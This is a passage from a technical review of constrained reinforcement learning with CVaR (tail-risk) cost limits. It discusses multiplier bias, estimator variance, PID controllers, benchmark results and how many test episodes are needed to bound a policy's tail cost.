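As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the last term vanishes as $n$ grows, so the average CVaR estimate ends up at or below the limit. The rule doesn't constrain the true CVaR, which may be higher or lower than the average estimate.

The accident-prone policy from the first section has a true CVaR of 100 at $\alpha=0.1$, but its refitted estimates average 74. With a limit of 75, about 61% of batches produce an estimate of 100 and raise $\lambda$. The other batches lower $\lambda$ by slightly more in total, so it has no lasting tendency to rise, and the policy can stay a third over its limit indefinitely.

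At a limit of 25 and the same $\alpha$, the bias has almost no effect. The readings average 25 when accidents occur in 2.6% of episodes, only slightly above the 2.5% that the limit allows.

The problem becomes serious again when $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha=0.02$, the tail of a 20-episode batch is less than one episode, so the refitted estimate is the cost of the worst episode. At an accident rate of 1.4% per episode, a quarter of the batches contain an accident and the estimates average 25, which is the limit, but the true CVaR is 71, nearly three times as high.

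A threshold that lags behind the policy, as in CPPO, tends to bias the CVaR estimates upwards, so the multiplier settles at a value that makes the policy more cautious than the designer intended.

### Why smaller tails are noisier

A more general rule implies the growth in relative variance (variance divided by the squared true value) that Tangri and Calliess proved for CVaR estimates. The rule also applies to Canary's moment bound and to a violation indicator, which is 1 for an episode over the limit and 0 otherwise.

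All three average a statistic that is zero for some episodes. Let $q$ be the probability that an episode contributes anything. Among contributing episodes, let $h$ be the mean squared contribution divided by the square of the mean contribution, which is at least 1. The relative variance of the average is then

$$\kappa^2=\frac{h}{qN}-\frac1N .$$

The indicator uses only episodes that break the limit, so $q$ is the violation probability $p$. CVaR uses the episodes beyond the VaR, so $q=\alpha$. The mean and second moment use every episode with a positive cost, so $q$ is the share of such episodes, which Tangri and Calliess call $f$. The relative variance is therefore proportional to $1/(pN)$ for the indicator, $1/(\alpha N)$ for CVaR, and $1/(fN)$ for the moment bound. The moment bound's relative variance stays constant as $\alpha$ shrinks, provided that costs are dense ($f>\alpha$).

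In the Gaussian example at $\alpha=0.1$, the worst tenth of episodes exceed the VaR by 4.7 on average, and the standard error of 4.3 is almost as large. At $\alpha=0.02$ the average excess is 3.7, and the formula gives a standard error of 7.8.

The same expression applies to the policy gradient, where each contribution also includes the gradient of the episode's log-probability. Since $h$ is at least 1, the relative variance of the CVaR gradient is at least $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha N)$. With 20 episodes at $\alpha=0.02$, the typical error in the gradient is at least 1.6 times as long as the gradient. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't reduce this ratio, because it scales both equally.

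The scaling result assumes that costs are non-negative, the limit and the VaR are positive, and no share of episodes costs exactly the VaR. The spread of the contributions, $h$, must stay bounded as the tail shrinks, and the two moments in Canary's constraint must not nearly cancel. The analysis also assumes a fixed policy, independent episodes and no critic.

For the constraint value, the true value in the denominator is the CVaR minus the limit. Tangri and Calliess also assume that this gap stays proportional to the average excess over the VaR. This assumption can fail, for example when costs are uniform between 0 and 100 and the distance from the limit is fixed. The average excess then shrinks with $\alpha$, so the CVaR constraint becomes easier to evaluate. The gradient does not become easier to estimate in this way, and its lower bound still holds.

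Canary's estimators differ slightly from the proposition's unbiased estimators, which require the true mean. Tangri and Calliess show that Canary's estimate of the constraint value follows the same rate to leading order. For the gradient, they prove only an upper bound of that order, under one additional moment condition.

In their IcyLake test with 30 seeds, the indicator, like CVaR, had higher relative variance at smaller tail fractions, for both the constraint value and its gradient.

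The moment bound loses its advantage when costs are sparse, because the VaR is then zero and CVaR uses the same episodes as the moments.

### Slower steps and larger batches

Halving the step size halves the effect of each noisy reading on $\lambda$, but it also slows the response to real violations. In the noise-free example above, reducing the step size from 0.05 to 0.0125 increases the number of updates needed to get under the limit from three to six.

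Updating the multiplier more slowly doesn't necessarily stop the oscillation either. On a four-legged robot task, Stooke and colleagues found that larger steps made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but very large steps made the multiplier jump between its extremes and lowered the final reward. Convergence proofs usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that training may then pass through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

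OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, also warns that a large initial multiplier or step size can reduce reward, while a small one can leave the constraint violated.

Larger batches reduce both noise and bias, but they require many more episodes per update. In the Gaussian example, it takes about 74 episodes to estimate the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ as precisely as 20 episodes estimate the mean. At $\alpha=0.02$, it takes about 240. If the total number of episodes is fixed, larger batches also mean fewer updates of both the policy and the multiplier.

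Averaging readings from several batches takes fewer resources, but it reduces only the noise, not the bias. The average of five refitted readings for the accident-prone policy is still 74 in expectation, whereas pooling the same 100 episodes and computing one CVaR from them gives 88. Pooling is therefore better if the policy has barely changed between batches, but after larger changes the old episodes no longer represent the current policy.

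### Adding a faster response

Stooke and colleagues replaced the usual update with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, the standard design in engineering. With $\Delta$ for the latest reading minus the limit, it sets

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\,\partial\right).$$

Here $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$, kept at or above zero, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the previous reading, or zero if the cost fell. The integral term alone gives the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and vanishes when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to rising cost before the limit is reached.

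If we add a proportional term with $K_P=0.1$ to the noise-free example and keep $K_I=0.05$, the CVaR falls from 45 to 17.8 instead of to 4.6. It then returns to the limit and overshoots it by less than 1, whereas without the proportional term it climbed back to 34.9.

Stooke and colleagues combined the controller with PPO and tested it on simulated robots that must avoid hazards. Proportional control reduced most of the oscillations to the level of the noise and kept reward high over a wide range of $K_I$. On one task, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot. They called the algorithm CPPO, for constraint-controlled PPO. It limits expected cost and is unrelated to Ying and colleagues' CPPO.

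The faster response also passes more noise to $\lambda$. With $K_P=0.1$, a standard error of 4.3 in the CVaR estimate shifts $\lambda$ by about 0.43 at every update, on top of the 0.22 from the integral term. The derivative term responds only to increases in the estimated CVaR, so noise makes it positive on average ($2.4K_D$ in the Gaussian example) even when the policy isn't changing. The integral term eventually offsets this average, but not the jumps from batch to batch.

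Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to cope with noisy estimates of mean cost. Tail estimates would need more smoothing, which would bring back some of the delay the controller is supposed to remove.

They also rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that the same settings work when rewards are ten times larger or smaller. Under a CVaR constraint, if accidents are rare, many batches have a tail gradient of zero, which leaves the scaling factor undefined.

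### How well the controllers work

Later tests on expected-cost limits are less favourable to PID control. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compares PID control with the ordinary gradient update in PPO, using 10 seeds per setting. The table gives the mean cost near the end of training on four navigation tasks.

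| Task | Gradient, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Gradient, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

At the limit of 10, the gradient update met the limit on all four tasks and PID on one. At 25, PID met it on three and the gradient update on one, although two of the gradient update's three violations were tiny. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither rule is consistently better, and that researchers should test safe algorithms at several limits. They also found that the rate at which reward changes with permitted cost differs between tasks and between limits on the same task.

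The comparison is not conclusive evidence against PID control. Spoor and colleagues set both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and omitted the derivative term, while Stooke and colleagues had obtained their damping with $K_P$ at 0.25 and 1. The two implementations may scale costs differently, but such a small proportional term probably had little effect. The comparison does show that PID control, like the ordinary update, requires tuning for each task.

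*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers in a version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. In its simulated car task, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 compared with 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes exceeded a higher cost (83 compared with 64). A controller that acts on the mean may therefore not reduce costs in the far tail.

Tangri and Calliess provide the most direct evidence on CVaR. They gave Ying and colleagues' CPPO a PID-controlled multiplier, set the tail fraction to 0.02, and searched over the multiplier's settings. On IcyLake, all 12 combinations of settings ended with 32% to 37% of episodes over the limit, and raising $\lambda$ to its maximum changed neither that rate nor the reward. They concluded that the CVaR penalty gave the policy no usable gradient, so the algorithm behaved like ordinary PPO.

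On EcoAnt, stronger proportional control lowered the violation probability until $K_P$ reached 600, where it was still about twice the 2% target. At 1,200 and above, the multiplier became unstable and reward collapsed. The two tasks seem to have different bottlenecks. A better controller might have improved the result on EcoAnt, but on IcyLake the multiplier had no useful signal to amplify.

### Anticipating the violation

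Two algorithms from 2026 try to correct the multiplier's delay in other ways, again for ordinary cost limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses active disturbance rejection control. An observer estimates the combined effect of everything that pushes the cost away from its target, and the controller compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this rule. The experiments, all in simulation, showed less oscillation during training. With CVaR estimates, the observer would have to separate real changes in the policy from sampling noise that can be just as large.

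In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the Lagrangian method as correcting violations only after they occur. Their algorithm adds a barrier penalty as the policy approaches the constraint limit and an extra reward to guide exploration near that limit. They report stable training.

A barrier method needs a reliable estimate of how far the policy's CVaR is below the limit. In the Gaussian example, a policy whose CVaR is 4.3 below the limit appears to exceed it in about 16% of batches. Stooke and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier logarithmic-barrier methods, which typically assume the policy already satisfies the constraint and so can fail when cost estimates are noisy.

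One can also add a correction to the policy update that depends on the estimated distance from the limit, without changing how $\lambda$ is updated. This compensates for a slow multiplier, but the distance is calculated from the same noisy tail estimate.

### Doing without a multiplier

Meng and colleagues' C-PPO has no multiplier to overshoot, because it uses the latest CVaR estimate to choose between raising reward and reducing cost. A wrong estimate misdirects only one round of updates. The disadvantage is that each round pursues only one of the two goals. With refitted readings, a policy that exactly meets the limit of 25 through accidents in 2.5% of episodes would get a pure reward update after 60% of batches and a pure cost update after the rest.

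CPO-style trust-region methods can impose the limit directly on every update. They carry no accumulated error from one batch to the next, and the trust region restricts the harm one bad estimate can do. Stooke and colleagues object to the extra computation, especially the line search that shortens each step until it satisfies the constraints. They cite a 2019 benchmark in which simpler Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO.

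A trust-region method's lack of memory is also a weakness when accidents are rare. For the accident-prone policy, 12% of batches contain no accident, and a method that relies on the refitted estimate takes a full step towards higher reward after each of them. With a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 25, a Lagrange multiplier of 2 would fall by only 0.25 after such a batch. Cost would still have almost twice the weight of reward, although the batch would supply no tail gradient for that weight to multiply.

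## Do trained policies keep the stated bound?

Noisy tail estimates and a slow multiplier matter only through their effect on the trained policy, and a separate test can measure that policy directly.

### What a test has to measure

A proper test freezes the policy and runs it on new episodes that were not used to train it or to choose it from saved versions. It computes the CVaR directly from the total costs of those episodes, without a Gaussian formula or a critic, and reports it with a confidence interval for each training seed, because an average over seeds can hide a bad policy. For example, if nine policies have a CVaR of 10 and a tenth has 150, the average is 24, which is within a limit of 25.

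The test also has to measure the quantity that the constraint limits. Discounting alone can change whether a policy passes. At $\gamma=0.99$, an accident that costs 100 at step 500 adds less than 1 to the discounted cost return, so a policy can meet a discounted limit of 25 even if every episode contains such an accident. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) divides each episode's cost by its length. On that scale, an episode that costs 10 over 100 steps is worse than one that costs 50 over 1,000 steps, although the second is worse under a limit on total episode cost.

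During training, the agent samples its actions, but many tests always take the mean action. Sampled and mean actions can have quite different costs, so the test should choose actions the same way the deployed policy will.

### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose the target is a violation probability of at most 2%. A policy that exceeds the limit in exactly 2% of episodes has probability $0.98^n$ of completing $n$ episodes without a violation, which first drops below 5% at $n=149$. So 149 episodes without a violation support the target with 95% confidence. If one violation occurs, the same confidence requires 236 episodes. Ten episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%, because a policy with that rate still has a 5% chance of completing all ten without one.

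A policy's violation probability also has to be well below the target for it to pass reliably. A policy with a true violation probability of 1% completes 149 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. A test that this policy would pass 80% of the time takes roughly 1,000 episodes. Testing several saved policies until one passes makes a false pass more likely. If ten policies all have a violation probability of 2%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 149 episodes without a violation.

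A CVaR is harder to bound than a violation probability, because no sample can rule out a rare accident with a far higher cost than any episode in the sample. An upper bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the cost distribution therefore requires the highest possible cost of an episode, $b$. *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) proved that the usual sample estimate converges exponentially fast when costs are bounded. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derived new bounds, which were significantly tighter than Brown's in most of its experiments.

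Their upper bound uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for $\delta\le 0.5$, the true share of episodes above any given cost is larger than the share in the sample by at most

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

In the worst case that this allows, a share $s$ of the cheapest episodes in the sample should really have had the maximum cost $b$. The bound is the CVaR after making that replacement:

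$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac1\alpha\left(s\,b+\int_0^{\alpha-s}\mathrm{VaR}_u(\hat C)\,du\right),$$

where $\hat C$ is the cost distribution in the sample. If $s$ is at least $\alpha$, the replaced episodes fill the whole tail and the bound is just $b$.

For example, the policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 2.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a true CVaR of 25 at $\alpha=0.1$. If the sample contains accidents at exactly that rate, the 95% upper bounds are as follows.

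| Test episodes | s | Bound if no episode can cost more than 100 | Bound if an episode can cost up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 63.7 | 412 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 37.2 | 147 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 28.9 | 63.7 |

With 100 episodes, $s$ is 0.12, so the bound equals the maximum cost regardless of the sampled costs. The bound can fall below the maximum only with at least 150 episodes for $\alpha=0.1$, or 3,745 for $\alpha=0.02$.

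The 2019 paper wrongly stated that the upper bound does not depend on $b$. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this, stating that the bound depends on the highest possible cost but not on the lowest. It also shows that as the tail shrinks, Thomas and Learned-Miller's margin grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ and Brown's in proportion to $1/\sqrt\alpha$. Going from the worst tenth to the worst fiftieth therefore multiplies them by 5 and 2.2, respectively. However, Brown's upper bound requires a continuous distribution, which rules out costs that are often exactly zero.

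*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) contains an inequality without that requirement. Its main term depends on the CVaR and less on the full range of costs, which makes the bound tighter when the maximum cost is far above the usual tail. For the sample of 1,000 episodes, if an episode can cost up to 1,000, the inequality gives an upper bound of about 176, compared with 412 in the table.

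If most episodes cost nothing, there is a simpler way. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives an upper limit on the CVaR for any threshold fixed before the test. With a threshold of 0, it implies

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le \frac{b\,\mathbb{P}(C>0)}{\alpha},$$

so the tester only has to count episodes with any cost. In the example with a maximum of 100, 25 such episodes out of 1,000 put the probability below about 3.5% with 95% confidence, and the CVaR below about 35 instead of 63.7. To show that the CVaR is at most 25 in this way takes 119 episodes without any cost if the maximum is 100, or 1,197 if it is 1,000.

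Many experimenters would instead use the bootstrap, which recomputes the CVaR on random resamples of the test episodes. Its intervals are usually narrower but have no guarantee at these sample sizes. If the test episodes contain no accidents, the resamples won't either, so the interval will be from 0 to 0.

All these methods assume that test and deployment episodes come from the same distribution. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) relaxes this assumption. It bounds the CVaR of one random quantity using samples of another, given a limit on how far their distributions differ, and recovers the 2019 bounds as a special case. For a robot trained in simulation, the hard part would be justifying that limit.

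### The Canary benchmark

Tangri and Calliess report the most extensive comparison of on-policy tail constraints in the September 2026 version of their paper on Canary, the method that bounds the tail using a mean and a variance. They trained 30 seeds of each method on three tasks, with a target violation probability of 0.02. The limits on undiscounted cost were 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake, where each visit to an icy tile now adds 1 to the cost.

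The baselines for Canary were ordinary PPO, CPPO, CVaR-CPO and a version of CPO that constrains the violation probability directly. The violation probabilities and rewards below are averages over the second half of training. A seed is within target if its average violation probability is at most 0.02.

| Task | Method | Violation probability | Seeds within target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
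| | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| | CPPO | 0.048 | 3% | 48 |
| | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| | PPO | 0.694 | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPPO | 0.045 | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| | PPO | 0.512 | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPPO | 0.354 | 0% | 1.0 |
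| | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
| | PPO | 0.308 | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary's averages on EcoAnt and PointGoal are slightly above the 0.1% and 0.9% implied by the earlier comparison with Gaussian tails, probably because that comparison used median seeds.

CPPO missed the target on average in every task, and on IcyLake it exceeded the limit more often than unconstrained PPO. CVaR-CPO did much better on PointGoal, where 26 of its 30 seeds met the target, the same number as Canary, and on IcyLake, where its average was right at the target. But on EcoAnt none of its seeds met the target, and its violation probability was nearly twice the allowed level.

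Tangri and Calliess describe Canary as the only method that reliably satisfies the constraint in every environment. This is fair for EcoAnt, and the difference between 26 and 16 compliant seeds on IcyLake is unlikely to be due to chance. On PointGoal, however, the two methods tied. Canary also violated the constraint on four seeds in each of two tasks, some by a large margin. With 26 IcyLake seeds at or below 2%, the reported standard error of 0.007 implies that at least one of the other four exceeded the limit in roughly 10% or more of its episodes.

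Canary complied with the limit but earned less reward than CVaR-CPO, by 34% on EcoAnt, 38% on PointGoal and 28% on IcyLake, although the PointGoal difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. It earned about 94% less than PPO on the two robot tasks, but PPO is a poor baseline because it broke the limit in more than half of its episodes there. The useful comparison would be with the best reward available to a policy with a violation probability of exactly 2%, which nobody has measured. On EcoAnt, CPPO broke the limit more often than Canary and also earned less reward.

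### From violation probability to CVaR

The benchmark reports violation probabilities because Canary targets a VaR limit. CPPO and CVaR-CPO instead constrain CVaR, which is never below VaR. A policy that misses the violation target therefore also breaks its CVaR limit, but meeting the target does not show that the CVaR limit holds. On EcoAnt, 29 CPPO seeds and 30 CVaR-CPO seeds missed the target, so they also broke their CVaR limit if their averages describe the policies accurately.

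A policy with a violation probability below 2% can still break the CVaR limit. On IcyLake, costs are whole numbers, so any episode over the limit of 5.5 costs at least 6. If the rest of the worst 2% of episodes cost 5, the CVaR is at most 5.5 only when no more than 1% of episodes are violations. A seed with a 1.6% violation rate would then meet the 2% target but break the CVaR limit. On PointGoal, if 1.5% of episodes exceed the limit of 100 and cost 120 on average, the next 0.5% would have to average 40 or less to keep the CVaR at 100. That would require an unusual gap in the cost distribution.

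CVaR-CPO's 26 compliant seeds on PointGoal are thus evidence about the VaR limit that its CVaR constraint implies. It is unknown how many of them met the CVaR constraint itself.

### Averages over training, and who ran the baselines

These numbers are averages over the second half of training, not measurements of a single frozen policy. Each average mixes many successive policies, so a seed can pass because good periods offset bad ones. Tangri and Calliess measure the variation by splitting that half into 12 blocks and subtracting the variation that random counting would produce. For Canary on EcoAnt, the remaining standard deviation was 0.0014, much smaller than its margin of 0.018 below the target. On IcyLake it was 0.0071 and the average margin was only 0.004, so a policy saved at an arbitrary point could easily be over the target. The final policies may be steadier than these figures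 suggest, because the learning rate fell linearly to zero during training.

Counting noise also affects the share of seeds within target. If PointGoal keeps the original task's 1,000-step episodes, half of its two million training steps is about 1,000 episodes per seed. A policy with a true rate of 2% would then have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and chance would determine whether its measured rate met the target. Individual seeds have no reported confidence intervals.

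The baselines come from researchers with a competing method, so their setup matters. The benchmark's CPPO limits the CVaR of a separate cost and keeps that limit fixed, while the version Ying and colleagues published is based on reward and has a moving limit. These changes make CPPO comparable with the other methods, but mean that its failures in the benchmark are not direct evidence about the original.

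Tangri and Calliess tuned CPPO more than any other method. They searched its multiplier settings with two seeds per combination on the robot tasks and five on IcyLake, then reran the best candidates with 30 seeds before choosing. They ran no search for Canary, CPO and CVaR-CPO, which kept CPO's default trust region. Careless multiplier settings are therefore unlikely to explain CPPO's poor results. CVaR-CPO, the stronger of the two CVaR methods, might have improved with tuning.

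Batch size is a bigger concern. All methods used the same rollouts, with 20 parallel simulations of 125 steps per update on PointGoal. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so only two or three finish per update on average, whereas a 2% tail contains one episode in 50. The benchmark shows that Canary, which is designed for this situation, performs better with small batches and a small tail fraction, but not how CPPO or CVaR-CPO would perform with several hundred episodes per update or at $\alpha=0.1$.

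### Tests of frozen policies

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, come closer to the test described above. They freeze each final policy, run it for 100 new episodes, each with a fresh layout, and average the ten highest undiscounted costs to estimate the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$. The limit is 25 throughout.

They first tested five standard algorithms that constrain the mean cost, on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, the estimated CVaR ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. In eight of the nine, the mean cost also exceeded 25, which guarantees that the CVaR does too. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. Its worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost, and the rest averaged about 6. Its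 reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

Next, Tetteh and Fleming tried stronger constraints, two of which use the tail. The first sets the Lagrange multiplier from the ten most recent training episodes, using either their CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. With ten episodes, that CVaR is the cost of the worst one, which would average 65 for the accident-prone policy, whose true CVaR is 100. The second adds a critic with 32 quantiles and penalises actions according to the CVaR it predicts.

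Neither approach worked on the navigation tasks. As the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero, while the CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Two further approaches, adding the remaining cost budget to the state and learning which states are still safe, failed in the same way on PointGoal1.

On two locomotion tasks, by contrast, OQ-SAC, a method that combines a quantile critic's CVaR with more optimistic exploration, brought the measured CVaR within the limit and kept its reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common on the locomotion tasks, while on the navigation tasks safe episodes were either rare or earned little.

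These tail-aware methods build on soft actor-critic, which reuses old data, so the results are only indirect evidence about PPO and trust-region methods. The test detects violations more reliably than it confirms compliance. A CVaR estimate several times the limit is hard to explain by chance, but an estimate just under the limit of 25 would be based on only ten tail episodes. With 100 episodes, the distribution-free upper bound on CVaR is the maximum possible cost. Each result in the first experiment averages one to four training runs.

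Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each (175 runs) and also measured CVaR. No competitor had both a higher mean reward and a lower mean CVaR than their own method, BCPPO, on any task. The comparison shows how the methods' CVaRs rank, but not whether they stay under a CVaR limit, because BCPPO limits the mean cost. The cost was artificial, combining a small penalty for large actions with a jump whenever values in the robot's observation became large enough. Hou and colleagues call it a controlled stress test. They used their own versions of CPPO and WCSAC.

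### What papers report

Most papers that propose a tail constraint don't report a sampled estimate of the trained policy's tail. The table lists what each method limits and the safety evidence from its main experiments.

| Method | Limited quantity | Main evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| TRC | CVaR, assuming Gaussian costs | CVaR from the same Gaussian formula |
| SDAC | Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | Mean cost rate, number of violations during training |
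| CPPO | CVaR of reward, with a moving limit | Mean reward and its spread across seeds |
| C-PPO | CVaR of the critic's predictions | That estimate, and how often the cost stays under its threshold |
| Lee and colleagues' method | CVaR over single time steps | Average cost of the last 10 episodes |
| QCPO | VaR | Violation probability |
| EVO | An extreme quantile | Average cost during training |
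| SL-SAC | CVaR | Mean episode cost |

QCPO's reported metric matches its constraint most clearly, because a VaR limit controls the probability of violation. The mismatch is more striking in SL-SAC. Tetteh and Fleming note that its Safety-Gymnasium tables give only the mean cost, although the algorithm already computes a sampled CVaR for its multiplier.

Kim and colleagues conclude that SDAC satisfies its constraint at $\alpha=0.25$ because the mean cost rate is below the threshold. The constraint requires the mean plus 1.27 standard deviations to be below it, so a policy can pass this check and still violate the constraint. They also count violations over all of training. This count is useful if training happens on a real robot, but it can mislead about the final policy, because a method that becomes safe early builds up fewer violations than a slower one even if it ends no safer.

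The 2025 paper by McCarthy and colleagues on ORAC, the method from which Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC, does report a sampled cost tail. It gives the CVaR after training at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.25, on modified versions of two navigation tasks. Those fractions are too large to show whether a policy keeps a bound on the worst tenth of outcomes. The accident-prone policy, for instance, meets a limit of 25 at $\alpha=0.5$ but not at 0.1.

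The standard tools don't encourage researchers to check more than the mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming describe Safety-Gymnasium as comparing algorithms by aggregate reward and cost per episode, which doesn't determine the tail of the cost distribution. Hou and colleagues point out that the OmniSafe library's versions of CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and FOCOPS, another method for limiting expected cost, all enforce the same limit on the mean cost. The usual evaluation of these algorithms therefore gives a mean cost to compare with the limit, but anyone who has kept the individual episode costs can compute the CVaR from the same runs.

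## Does a CVaR limit beat a stricter limit on expected cost?

A designer who worries about bad episodes can set a stricter limit on expected cost, which is easier to estimate than CVaR. A CVaR constraint is worth its noisier estimates only if it produces policies that earn more reward at the same tail cost than policies trained under the stricter limit.

### The case for lowering the limit

Under the Gaussian formula, a CVaR limit of $d$ is equivalent to

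$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d-k(\alpha)\,\sigma,$$

which is an expected-cost limit with a safety margin of $k(\alpha)$ standard deviations. Suppose every policy that training could produce has a standard deviation of 10. At $\alpha=0.1$, a CVaR limit of 42.5 then allows exactly the policies with a mean cost of at most 25. An ordinary algorithm with an expected-cost limit of 25 would allow the same policies. From 20 episodes, it would also estimate its constraint with a standard error of 2.2 instead of 4.3.

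Even if some policies' costs are more spread out than others', every CVaR limit allows the same policies as some expected-cost limit, provided that policies with a lower mean cost always have a lower CVaR too.

When costs are rare, a CVaR limit is exactly equivalent to a stricter limit on expected cost, with no Gaussian assumption needed. If at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have any cost, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains all of it, so the CVaR is the mean divided by $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, a CVaR limit of 25 is therefore an expected-cost limit of 2.5. Two trained policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested come close to this case. One had a mean cost of 0.1 and a CVaR of 1.0 on a hopping task, and the other had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204 on a pushing task (the second ratio is slightly above ten because of rounding).

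Even if costs are common, the CVaR of a nonnegative cost is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$, so any policy that meets an expected-cost limit of $\alpha d$ has a CVaR of at most $d$. But this stricter limit may reduce reward by ruling out policies that meet the CVaR limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a policy that costs exactly 20 in every episode meets a CVaR limit of 25 but far exceeds the corresponding expected-cost limit of 2.5.

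### When the mean ranks policies in the wrong order

Lowering the limit on expected cost doesn't favor the policy with the better tail if that policy has the higher expected cost. The CVaRs in the following example come from the Gaussian formula at $\alpha=0.1$.

| Policy | Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 28.8 | 80 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 50.1 | 100 |
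| C | 10 | 5 | 18.8 | 60 |

A CVaR limit of 40 rules out B and leaves A as the best choice, with a reward of 80. No expected-cost limit makes A the best choice, because every limit that allows A also allows B, which earns more. An expected-cost limit below 15 rules out both A and B, leaving only C. A designer who lowers the expected-cost limit until the tail is acceptable therefore ends up with a reward of 60.

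The comparison depends on the rewards as much as the costs. If A earned more than B, A would already be the best policy under an expected-cost limit of 20, and the CVaR limit would add nothing. A CVaR limit has an advantage only when the policies with the highest rewards have costs with a low mean and a wide spread.

Tangri and Calliess's IcyLake grid world shows how such a conflict can arise without Gaussian costs. In its January 2026 version, ten snow tiles cost exactly 20. Ten ice tiles cost 15 on average, but because the agent may slip several times, their CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 33.5. If an agent must cross either ten snow tiles or ten ice tiles, lowering its expected-cost limit from 20 to 15 forces it onto the ice and makes the worst episodes more costly.

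The same condition applies to individual policy updates. In TRC, the gradient of the constraint is the gradient of the mean plus $k(\alpha)$ times the gradient of the standard deviation. If the two gradients point the same way, the tail term only strengthens the push against cost, which a lower mean limit could also do. The tail term changes which actions the update discourages only if some actions affect the standard deviation and the mean in different proportions.

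Trained policies sometimes rank differently by mean cost than by tail cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on fresh episodes, the rankings reversed for several pairs of methods, and the table below gives one example from each of two tasks. TRPO-, SAC- and PPO-Lagrangian are versions of TRPO, soft actor-critic and PPO that use a Lagrange multiplier to limit the mean cost. Each row is an average over three training runs.

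| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.5 | 90 | 297 |

On both tasks, a designer who chose the method with the lower mean cost would get a worse cost tail. But the method with the better tail also earned more reward each time, so neither example has the conflict between reward and tail cost that makes a CVaR limit necessary. Both examples also compare different algorithms with the same stated limit of 25, rather than one algorithm with several limits.

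### TRC against lower mean limits

In 2022, Kim and Oh compared TRC with expectation-based methods at several limits. They used the goal task from Safety Gym, an older benchmark than Safety-Gymnasium. A robot has to reach a goal without entering any of eight randomly placed hazard zones, and the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. Reward measures progress towards the goal, and cost rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to a hazard. The robots were a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Doggo already had a trained walking controller, so the agent only had to choose where to walk.

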